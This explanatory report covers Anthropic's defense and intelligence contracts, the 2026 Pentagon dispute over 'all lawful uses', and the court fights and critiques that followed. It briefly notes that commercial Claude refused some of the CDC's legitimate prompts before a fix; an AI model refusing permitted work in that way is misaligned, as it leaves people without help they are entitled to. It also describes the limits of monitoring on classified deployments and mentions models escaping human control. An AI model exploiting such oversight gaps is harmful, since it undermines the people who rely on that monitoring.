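# Anthropic's defense and intelligence work and the dispute over its limits on military use

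## Anthropic's safety promise and how Claude reaches classified networks

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops Claude, a large language model. Such models are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write and run code, and carry out longer tasks with little supervision. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of making AI safe. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic conceded most points but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare, in which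 weapons select and attack targets without a human decision, or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems. Two federal courts, ruling under different laws, have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could do this.

Critics say Anthropic promised safety, then sought military money and loosened its rules to get it. The company and its defenders point to the refusal and the consequences the company faced for it. The administration objects to a private supplier deciding which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. Much of the disagreement is about what Anthropic promised and how much a developer can control once its model is running on a classified network.

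### The promise

Anthropic's first public statement, a funding announcement of May 28, 2021, was mostly about research. Anthropic (2021) described itself as "an AI safety and research company" that had raised $124 million. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploying them "in a way that benefits people". The company had technical safety work in mind, such as making large models more dependable, finding ways to see what goes on inside them, and working human feedback into their development. The announcement did not mention governments or armies.

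The legal promise dates from the same year. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Willison (2026), a software developer, read copies of the charter and found that the 2021 text committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions use the phrase "for the long term benefit of humanity". In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it must balance this purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

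Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that public benefit status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. To address this, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and would in time choose most of the board. The trust can now appoint four of the seven directors, though the seven co-founders could dissolve it with the backing of a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

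Anthropic also holds that safety and sales usually go together. In its account of the trust, it says that safety research needs the most advanced models and that commercial success helps pay for them. On that view, a government contract is not in itself a lapse and may even serve the mission. This makes it harder than it first appears to prove that Anthropic bent its principles for revenue.

None of these texts rules out military customers either, so selling Claude to the military does not by itself break a promise. In the complaint it filed against the government on March 9, 2026, Anthropic called its beliefs "fully compatible with responsible use of Claude by the Department of War" and listed offensive cyber operations, support for military operations and intelligence analysis among the things Claude can do there. The forum post *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation* reproduces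 the complaint.

Defense and intelligence work puts Anthropic's safety promise under strain. Armies kill people and spy agencies watch them, and whether that benefits humanity depends on who does it, to whom and under what law. A company that has pledged to benefit everyone takes a side when it supplies one state's military. The technology is also fallible. The complaint concedes that Claude can confidently give false information and can answer the same prompt in two different ways. Such errors matter more in a list of targets than in a sales report. Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking how the customer uses the model, and the Pentagon can use its large budget to press for looser terms.

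Anthropic told the District Court for the Northern District of California that dropping its two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If these two restrictions were essential, Anthropic owes some explanation of why the others it gave up earlier were not.

### From the developer to the agency

An ordinary customer uses Claude over the internet, sending text to a data center and getting text back. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so the model has to run inside them. Anthropic trains the model and hands over a finished copy, which a cloud provider hosts on computers approved for secret information. A prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government, builds Claude into its own software, which the agency's staff then use.

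On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced an arrangement under which Palantir put Claude inside its AI Platform, which ran on Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. An analyst with thousands of pages of reports to read could then ask for a summary without leaving the program that already held them.

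The district court described deployed models as static, meaning that Anthropic cannot patch one and must train a new model to replace it. Before each replacement goes into service, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own security tests and evaluations, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. These findings rest largely on a declaration from Anthropic's side, but the government offered no evidence against it, despite having strong reason to contest it.

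Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms that say what customers may not do with Claude, binds whoever signs it. The partners whose platforms offer Claude to the Pentagon agreed to it, so Anthropic's limits reached many military users through another company's contract. In July 2025, Anthropic also announced a two-year agreement directly with the Pentagon to build prototypes. The government may spend up to $200 million under the agreement, but Anthropic may receive much less. Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar agreements.

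Security grades come into this at the hosting stage. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), its security guide for cloud companies, sorts systems by the most sensitive information they may hold:

| Impact Level | Information the system may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that needs no special controls |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but still needs protection |
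| 5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret |

Impact Level 6 (IL6) is one step below top secret, according to the news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* (2024). The level applies to the hosting environment, so when Anthropic and Palantir said that Claude was available at IL6, they meant that it ran inside a Palantir system that already had that accreditation.

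The government vets the company separately. A Pentagon security agency spent 18 months examining Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows the company to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude also received approval for work at Impact Levels 4 and 5. These security approvals address the risk of leaks, intruders and untrustworthy staff, but they don't establish whether Claude's answers are reliable enough to help choose a target.

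### Training, monitoring and contract

A developer can try to control how its model is used by training the model, running software that monitors it, or writing terms into a contract. The district court considered all three, and Anthropic's position differs sharply between them.

Anthropic trains Claude with alignment techniques to make it follow human values and intentions more reliably, and as a result Claude refuses some requests. The training still shapes Claude's behavior on a sealed network, where nobody from the company is watching. Anthropic has also trained for fewer refusals. Its complaint describes Claude Gov, the versions built for national security customers, as less likely to refuse work with classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

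Monitoring software runs alongside the commercial version of Claude, where it looks for activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the software only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

Technical limits can get in the way of legitimate users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. The government later cited the episode repeatedly in court, though the judge found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix.

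By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's partner platforms was looser than the commercial one, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called this limit purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly observe whether it is followed. If a military unit broke the terms, Anthropic would presumably learn of it from the customer, a contractor or the press, and could then complain, sue or decline to supply the next model.

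The 2026 dispute was over contract terms. An "all lawful uses" clause would have removed Anthropic's own list of forbidden uses without changing the model, leaving the law as the only limit on how the Pentagon could use it.

### Telling sincerity from show

Safety-washing means presenting a company as safer or more principled than its conduct warrants, for commercial or political gain. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because a company that was only pretending would lose too much by doing it.

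Suppose that refusing a customer's demand loses a company *L* in business and brings it *G* in goodwill, recruits and other customers. A company that cares only about money refuses when *G* is greater than *L*. A company that also puts a value *P* on its principles refuses when *G + P* is greater than *L*. Both companies refuse when *G* is greater than *L*, so a refusal is evidence of principle only when *L* is greater than *G*. *L* and *G* must be the amounts the company expected when it decided, since an unexpected windfall is poor evidence of motive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point to the Associated Press about Anthropic's share sale, saying that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly".

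If Anthropic loosened its rules while it stood to gain money, that would support the charge of safety-washing, but the timing alone would not prove it. Anthropic's general policy forbids surveillance of people without their consent. An intelligence agency could do very little of its ordinary work under that rule, so Anthropic was bound to rewrite some rules for such a customer. The evidence against Anthropic is stronger in cases where it dropped a restriction it had earlier defended on safety grounds and gave no better reason than that the customer wanted it gone.

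A limit is also suspect if it never restricts the customer in practice. A company can easily forbid something its customer does not want to do and still get good publicity for the ban, so it matters whether the customer ever pushed against the limit. The Pentagon did push against Anthropic's limits, but that does not show that it planned either of the forbidden uses. A government may object on principle to a supplier having a veto.

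A refusal counts in Anthropic's favor if it harms the company, and counts for more if the company could foresee the harm. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei and colleagues that unless they agreed by 5 p.m. on February 27, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He also said the Pentagon might compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. It is not known how likely Amodei thought Hegseth was to carry out the threat.

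The refusal is weaker evidence that Anthropic acted on principle if admiration for it brought in more business than the Pentagon took away. A company with no principles might have done the same if it had foreseen that gain. Anthropic's expectations in late February therefore deserve as much attention as its later revenue.

### Main dates

Most of these dates come from the district court, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

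- **November 7, 2024:** Anthropic and Palantir announce that US defense and intelligence agencies will get access to Claude.
- **March 2025:** The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov.
- **July 2025:** The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- **Fall 2025:** The Pentagon asks Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude.
- **February 24, 2026:** Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree.
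- **February 27, 2026:** President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces the supply chain risk designation.
- **March 4, 2026:** Anthropic receives two designation letters, one under Section 3252 of the US military code and one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).
- **March 26, 2026:** The federal district court in northern California temporarily blocks the Section 3252 designation and the February 27 orders.
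- **August 27, 2026:** The same court strikes down the Section 3252 designation.
- **September 25, 2026:** The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upholds the FASCSA designation.
- **October 13, 2026:** Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

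## The charge that defense work bends Anthropic's principles to revenue

When Anthropic announced the Palantir deal in November 2024, some of the people who had taken its safety promise most seriously objected. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote, "So much for putting safety first." Critics made more detailed arguments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites where people worried about catastrophic risks from AI discuss them. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that Anthropic could not inspect the hardware on which agencies would run Claude, and concluded that the company used "safety" to mean preventing unintended harm, not harm the customer intends. A LessWrong commenter predicted that Anthropic would allow weapons development if it became profitable enough, arguing that usage policies were never commitments.

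Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the deal on LessWrong, arguing that anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously has to work with the US government, and that trying to rule out every possible government misuse distracts from that. At least one regular critic of the company agreed, doubting that the main dangers of AI come from military technology or intelligence analysis.

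Some of these critics object to military work itself, and others to a gap between Anthropic's words and its conduct. Anthropic never promised to avoid military work, which weakens the charge of hypocrisy, and its refusal in February 2026 is evidence that it meant what it said about two limits. Neither fact answers a pacifist or someone who opposes AI target lists, because their objections don't depend on Anthropic's sincerity. What Anthropic wanted the money for, and how much it wanted it, also matter only to the charge of hypocrisy.

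### Supplying targeting and intelligence work at all

Peace campaigners make the broadest objection. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) told the United Nations in 2025 that AI lacks the compassion needed for complex ethical choices and the accuracy needed to apply the laws of war. WILPF was not writing about Anthropic, but its argument applies to any AI that helps a military use force. One reply is that the Pentagon would use AI anyway, since Google, OpenAI and xAI hold similar agreements. That reply addresses only consequences, and many people refuse to make weapons even though they know someone else will.

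Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who once worked on safety at OpenAI, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued that the safety debate had focused on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and largely ignored intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where AI already puts civilians' lives at risk. They also warned that commercial models learn from personal data, which can then be used for surveillance and target lists. They concluded that military systems may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial models. They had in mind arrangements like the use of Claude inside Palantir's software.

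Six months later, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accused AI companies of "safety revisionism". To an engineer, a system is safe when the risk of harm in a particular use falls below a level that society has agreed to tolerate. On one industrial scale, for example, the maximum failure rate ranges from one in ten times a system is needed to one in 10,000. AI developers instead test a model's general abilities and alignment, with no agreed failure rate for a given military task. Khlaaf and Myers West say this leaves the companies to decide how many deaths are acceptable, a decision they think belongs to elected governments. In September 2026, The Intercept reported on Pentagon contracts under which AI companies forecast the risks of their own products. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest.

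Anthropic can answer that the Pentagon and the cloud providers run their own tests before a new model goes into service, so its own assessment isn't the only check. But those tests can reassure outsiders only if outsiders know what counts as a pass.

During the 2026 dispute, Khlaaf called Anthropic's position "safety theater" in a statement for AI Now. Khlaaf argued that if Anthropic admits its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable to recommend targets to a human. The human is prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust whatever a machine recommends.

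Khlaaf's conclusion depends on human reviewers catching few of a model's errors. If a model picks a wrong target with probability *e* and a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the errors, the chance of a wrong strike is *e*(1 − *c*). With *e* at 10% and a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten, that chance is 1%. A model could therefore be unfit to act alone but acceptable under review, so Anthropic's position is not contradictory. But if a tired reviewer catches only two in ten, the chance is 8%, and the reviewed system is almost as error-prone as one acting alone. A faster system may also propose far more targets in a day. Anthropic cannot measure *c* because it does not see how officers use Claude's output.

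After Anthropic filed to sell shares, Overton (2026) made a related complaint in *Anthropic's prospectus*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence. Overton argued that the company's own disclosures reveal the limits of both AI safeguards and human oversight.

### Working through Palantir

Another complaint is that selling through a prime contractor keeps Anthropic from knowing how customers use its model. In 2024, a LessWrong commenter cited Edward Snowden's revelations that US intelligence agencies had ignored limits on domestic spying. The commenter argued that if all use of Claude was classified, there was little reason to expect a contract to restrain the agencies.

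Events in early 2026 gave this more weight. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that Claude ended up on the screens of officials monitoring the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, because it was available through Palantir and Amazon. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, later alleged that Anthropic had been asking whether the military had used its models in the raid and that Palantir had passed this on. Fortune (2026) reported the allegation along with Anthropic's denial that it had discussed specific operations with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. Both versions are uncomfortable for Anthropic, since it either had to ask because it did not know, or did not ask and was relying on others to notice a breach. Asked whether Claude had a part in the February 28 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Amodei told Bloomberg that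 the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models.

Anthropic would be equally unable to see prompts under a direct contract for use on a classified network, because the network itself hides them, so Palantir is not really the cause. An Anthropic employee replied on LessWrong that the company's published terms also applied to the partnership. This shows that the rules covered Palantir's customers, but not that anyone at Anthropic could tell whether those customers followed them. One commenter proposed letting a few Anthropic employees review how agencies used the model. A company that wanted to keep control over end use could have made such a review a condition of sale. An agency might well have refused, and Anthropic would then have had to choose between the sale and the oversight.

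### Protection for Americans only

In his statement of February 26, Amodei opposed mass surveillance of Americans and supported lawful foreign intelligence. Jacobine (2026) reposted the statement on the EA Forum as *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The first commenter, a non-American who had generally considered Anthropic a responsible company, asked whether it thought mass surveillance of everyone else was fine.

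Irion (2026), who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, explained in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that the US Constitution restricts government surveillance of domestic communications, while US law expressly authorizes the interception of foreigners' communications abroad. Anthropic's limit follows the same line, adding contractual protection only for people who already have constitutional protection. Irion also doubted that contracts would work for anyone and called for binding international rules.

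The best reply is that governments have far more power over their own citizens than over foreigners. A government that watches its own people can jail dissenters and keep itself in office, which a foreign intelligence service usually cannot do. When LessWrong users debated this in 2026, one objected that the United States had given Indonesia lists of communists during the massacres of 1965 and 1966. Even if domestic surveillance is worse, that justifies a stricter rule at home but doesn't explain the lack of a comparable rule abroad. Since Anthropic's charter refers to humanity, this is one of the better arguments that the company falls short of its stated principles. But a ban on all large-scale foreign surveillance would probably have ruled out much of the intelligence work Anthropic had openly agreed to support.

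Some critics take the point too far. The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand* claimed that Anthropic sets hardly any limits on using Claude to kill foreigners. But the limit on autonomous warfare applies regardless of the target's nationality, and most of the people the US military targets are foreigners. *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation?*, a LessWrong post by an EU citizen, inferred from Anthropic's references to two red lines that the company would now let the US military run disinformation campaigns against Europeans, perhaps over Greenland. Another user pointed out that Anthropic's published exceptions for government customers kept its ban on disinformation. The author replied that the passage gave only an example and that other agreements were secret. That is possible, but Anthropic's description of two uses as red lines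 does not show that it has agreed to all others.

### An objection that can lapse

Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. On the EA Forum, a user called quinn pointed out that Anthropic's limit on surveillance is a matter of political principle, while its objection to the weapons is that they are "not wrong but early." Quinn expected Anthropic to supply such weapons once the models were good enough, and worried that some employees cheering the refusal had not realized this.

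Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, read the statement the same way: "It is not a point of principle." Wittes, who edits the national security law site Lawfare, supported Anthropic's lawsuit and called its position righteous. But he suspected the dispute over weapons was largely hypothetical, because the military had no fully autonomous weapons it wanted Claude to run.

Groups that oppose these weapons on principle have objections that better technology would not resolve. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that holding operators or developers accountable for such systems would be difficult, and called for a treaty to ban and regulate them. Jacobine wrote under Amodei's statement that dictators have often had to worry that soldiers would refuse to shoot their own people. An army of machines would remove that check, and more reliable machines would remove it more completely.

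In Anthropic's defense, an objection based on facts ought to change when the facts do. Amodei also asked for "proper guardrails", so accuracy was not his only condition. But the statement did not specify what error rate, test or form of oversight would be enough, the same gap that Khlaaf and Myers West found in AI safety generally. Without such a standard, Anthropic would decide for itself when the objection no longer applied, and it would stand to earn money by dropping it. The objection may still be sincere, but people who oppose autonomous weapons altogether cannot count on Anthropic to remain an ally for long.

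### The safety pledge dropped on the same day

Critics also had a recent example of Anthropic giving up a safety commitment. Since 2023 the company had published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy with a looser one on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum.

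Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* said that the two stories together "arguably paint a chilling picture". Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) went further and described the old pledge as a hindrance to the company's relationship with the Pentagon. A source told CNN, in a story carried by KRDO, that the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks. The Anthropic employee who led the revision wrote on the EA Forum that they had pushed for it for about a year. The revision also gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for, because the pledge covered when Anthropic would pause its own work, not what the military could do with finished models.

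The comparison also hurts Anthropic because the company loosened a restriction it had advertised, partly for commercial reasons. It said that shortcomings in the old policy could hinder its ability to compete. The change is stronger evidence of bending principles to revenue than the Palantir deal, which broke no promise. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Still, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company loses trust when it walks back promises, even soft ones and even for good reasons.

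### The refusal as marketing

The American Conservative paraphrased Jack Poulson, an independent journalist who left Google over its work on a censored search engine for China, as saying that the feud might be "a calculated marketing strategy". On this account, Anthropic wanted to please liberal employees and customers who dislike Trump while still selling governments the tools to watch and kill their enemies. Lorenz (2026), in *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Kill People Without Checks*, quoted an AI ethics expert warning against "falling for the theatrics". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted, less harshly, that the stance could help Anthropic recruit idealistic engineers before its expected share sale.

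These motives are plausible, and Claude did pass ChatGPT in app downloads that March, but that doesn't show the gain was the reason for the decision. Poulson's other findings also fit the theory badly, because a company that had courted government agencies for years had more to lose by falling out with them. He uncovered a booklet from a 2023 meeting at which Anthropic representatives discussed intelligence uses of language models with senior CIA officials, and he pointed out that the company had hired a longtime Palantir employee to lead its sales to the US government.

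Anthropic's tone is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it was performing for the president's opponents. Amodei offered to go on serving the military on "expansive terms", and a later statement was so conciliatory that Techdirt mocked it in *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026). On the EA Forum, a user called Pablo complained that people find something negative to say about Anthropic whatever it does. The complaint is unfair to critics such as Khlaaf, who would be satisfied if the company stopped supplying targeting systems. But it is a reasonable answer to anyone who attributes the contracts to greed and the refusal to advertising, because on that view nothing Anthropic did could count as evidence of principle.

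## The case that Anthropic serves democracies and holds its limits at a cost

Amodei has argued since 2024 that democracies need the best AI to defend themselves. If he is right, selling Claude to the Pentagon is part of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the company turned down terms a rival was ready to accept, even though it knew the Pentagon had threatened to blacklist it.

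### Why a safety company would arm democracies

Amodei first set out the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He expected AI to improve health almost by default, but he did not expect it to favor peace or democracy in the same way. AI can help either side in a conflict, and it gives autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", a name he borrowed from a then-forthcoming paper by the research organization RAND. A coalition of democracies would take the lead in AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it.

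The argument depends on the kind of AI Amodei expects, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compared a war against a state that alone controlled such AI to a war between humans and mice. Like Jacobine, he worried that machines would carry out orders a dictator's soldiers might refuse. Because each generation of AI can help build the next, an early lead might also keep growing. He was not confident that nuclear weapons would deter such a state, since its AI might find ways to track submarines or disable early-warning satellites. He concluded that only comparably powerful AI could defend against it.

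On this view, a lasting AI dictatorship is one of the catastrophes a safety company exists to prevent, alongside engineered plagues and models that escape human control. Amodei thought people should probably worry more about governments and other large actors seizing power with AI than about terrorists misusing it. He said this was why Anthropic supplied defense and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied democracies, and he named the defense of Ukraine and Taiwan as high priorities. If these premises are right, it would be odd for Anthropic to stay out of defense work.

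Amodei wrote much more in the 2026 essay than in the earlier one about what democracies might do with these tools. He compared armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He wanted them to use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines". He considered fully autonomous weapons a harder case because a democracy might need them to defend itself. He mainly feared that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, so he asked for great caution and for oversight, possibly involving Congress or the courts.

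These red lines don't quite match the two limits Anthropic defended a month later. The company held out over autonomous warfare, the harder case, but not over propaganda. According to its complaint, it had otherwise largely accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic had a separate reason for the weapons limit, since it had never trained or tested Claude for that use. It is harder to explain why it left out propaganda, unless it thought the Pentagon had no interest in it. The essay appeared after the Pentagon had begun pressing for the new clause, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's principles came before the dispute, and the older usage policy is better evidence.

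### What a company that wanted only revenue would have done

The argument from conduct is that a company concerned only with money would have signed. By the time President Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, one competitor had indicated that it would accept "all lawful uses", and another was reportedly inclined to, according to Anthropic's complaint. Signing would have kept Anthropic on the classified networks, and few customers would have singled it out for accepting the same terms as its rivals.

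Refusing was also riskier because the Pentagon could turn to willing rivals, so it had less reason to back down. Anthropic had some leverage, since officials had said that replacing Claude would be painful, but that leverage was shrinking. Amodei also promised to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another provider if it chose to, which a company bluffing to get a better deal would have had little reason to do.

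But being the only company to refuse also made Anthropic stand out, and it may have expected some benefit from that. Amodei had written in January that many people warned him Anthropic's public disagreements with government policy could bring unfavorable treatment, yet its valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year since it began speaking out. He meant this to encourage other companies, but it also shows he had seen Anthropic grow while speaking out on principle. Still, arguing for export controls is much less dangerous than defying a defense secretary's deadline, and he could not have known from that year how a blacklisting would turn out.

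### Who supported Anthropic in court

Several groups filed amicus briefs, which let outsiders to a lawsuit advise the court. Some endorsed at least one of Anthropic's limits, while others objected mainly to the government's response.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), two nonprofits that work on privacy, gave the surveillance limit its fullest defense. In the brief attached to the ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit in March, they wrote that Anthropic "was right to insist on guardrails against mass domestic spying". They explained why a promise to obey the law would not be enough:

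- **Purchased data:** Agencies can buy information from commercial brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data.
- **Analysis by AI:** Such records often come without names. AI can match phones to people and combine their movements with web browsing and social media posts, work that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months.
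- **Secret interpretations:** Government lawyers secretly approved warrantless wiretapping after September 11, 2001, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. The government also often prevents courts from reviewing surveillance, by not telling the people it has watched or by invoking state secrets.

Amodei had made a similar argument. He thought the government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have listened to all those recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and infer the loyalties of millions of people. The evidence from the ACLU and CDT makes this less hypothetical, since the Pentagon already buys some of the data that such surveillance would use. It shows that the surveillance limit could restrict something the law allows, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for it. The two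 groups left autonomous weapons out of their brief, so their support covers only half of Anthropic's position.

Four technology trade associations filed TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) in April. Their members include government contractors, many of which use Claude. They argued that Congress has for 30 years told agencies to buy commercial products on commercial terms where possible, and that procurement law does not let the Pentagon find a supply chain risk because of a disagreement over such terms. They also accused the Pentagon of skipping required steps, such as considering less drastic measures. Contractors also faced a practical problem, because they often cannot tell which parts of their software Claude helped write. The associations' argument is for predictable contracting, and it would apply equally to a company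 that had refused the Pentagon's terms for selfish reasons.

A coalition ranging from the libertarian Cato Institute to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, focused mainly on free speech. In FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), filed in the California case in June, the coalition called the Pentagon's response a "temper tantrum" and made two constitutional arguments. The first was that Claude's design expresses its makers' values, so the government could not force Anthropic to change what Claude says or refuses. This argument fits the facts poorly, because the disputed clause would have changed the contract, not the model. The second argument, which is stronger, was that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The coalition cited a memorandum in which the Pentagon's Emil Michael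 described those statements as "openly hostile" and about "brand-building".

Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their companies stood to win the work Anthropic lost. Former military and national security officials filed one too, and their support is hard to attribute to a general objection to military AI.

This breadth of support is good evidence that the designation alarmed people well outside Anthropic's circle. It is weaker evidence of Anthropic's principles, because someone can think the government broke the law and still believe Anthropic was wrong to refuse or was acting for show.

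### Whether "democracies first" limits a democracy

Amodei's argument would be a poor guide if it justified anything a democratic government wanted, and the 2024 version comes close to doing so. In it, Amodei acknowledged injustices within democracies but set no limits on what their armed forces could do with AI. The 2026 version sets limits, but they mostly protect a democracy's own citizens, which leaves the critics' complaint about foreigners largely unanswered. Amodei did say, however, that some large-scale surveillance and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity.

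To apply his test, someone also has to judge when a practice makes a democracy too much like its adversaries. Bulk collection of foreign communications resembles what autocracies do, yet Anthropic accepts foreign intelligence work. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, objected that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a US government that had just invaded another country. An elected government can still fight an unjust war, so Anthropic has to rely on the judgment of the government it supplies about individual operations.

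Amodei partly anticipated this. He wrote that safeguards against using the military against a country's own people were already eroding in some democracies, so he wanted limits. The refusal a month later shows that his argument can lead Anthropic to say no to its own government. But he didn't say how far a democracy would have to decline before Anthropic should stop supplying it. That threshold matters because the company cannot shut down a model already running on a classified network.

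### Whether it feeds an arms race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads a group working on AI safety, attacked the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He objected to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He argued that if the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race" because he expected AGI to arrive before anyone knew how to control it, so that both sides would lose no matter who finished first. He instead wanted each country to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, allow AI tools that met them, and hold back AGI until its makers could show that they could control it.

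Amodei would reply that holding back is safe only if autocracies do the same, and he is skeptical of most international cooperation on AI. He also wants to slow China by denying it chips, which could give democracies more time to work on safety. Tegmark's reasoning suggests that China would treat being denied chips as part of the race.

A commenter on Tegmark's post pointed out that the disagreement depends on how much racing changes two risks. If racing lowers the chance of a lasting dictatorship by *d* and raises the chance of losing control of AI by *c*, and the two outcomes are equally bad, then racing makes sense only when *d* is greater than *c*. The commenter guessed that Amodei would put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it, well above the 5 to 25 percent the commenter attributed to him for an AI catastrophe. Those figures could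 explain why he favors racing, but they are a stranger's guess at his views. Nobody can reliably measure *d* or *c*.

The objection is stronger against building ever more powerful models than against selling them to the Pentagon. Tegmark counted the military AI of 2024 as a controllable tool, which his plan would allow if it met safety standards. Amodei's sale of Claude for intelligence analysis is therefore compatible with Tegmark's position, but his use of the threat from China as a reason to build quickly conflicts with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a fairly sympathetic reader, wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's 2026 essay made him think slightly better of Anthropic, but he rejected its adversarial framing and its acceptance of racing.

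### How much one refusal can show

Amodei may have refused partly because he feared losing staff, expected to win in court or simply disliked being threatened. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that Anthropic acts on principle. The observer thinks a principled company would refuse such a demand nine times in ten, while a company that wanted only revenue would refuse three times in ten because the publicity might increase its revenue. The refusal should then raise the observer's confidence from 50 to 75 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a refusal can be evidence of principle without proving it.

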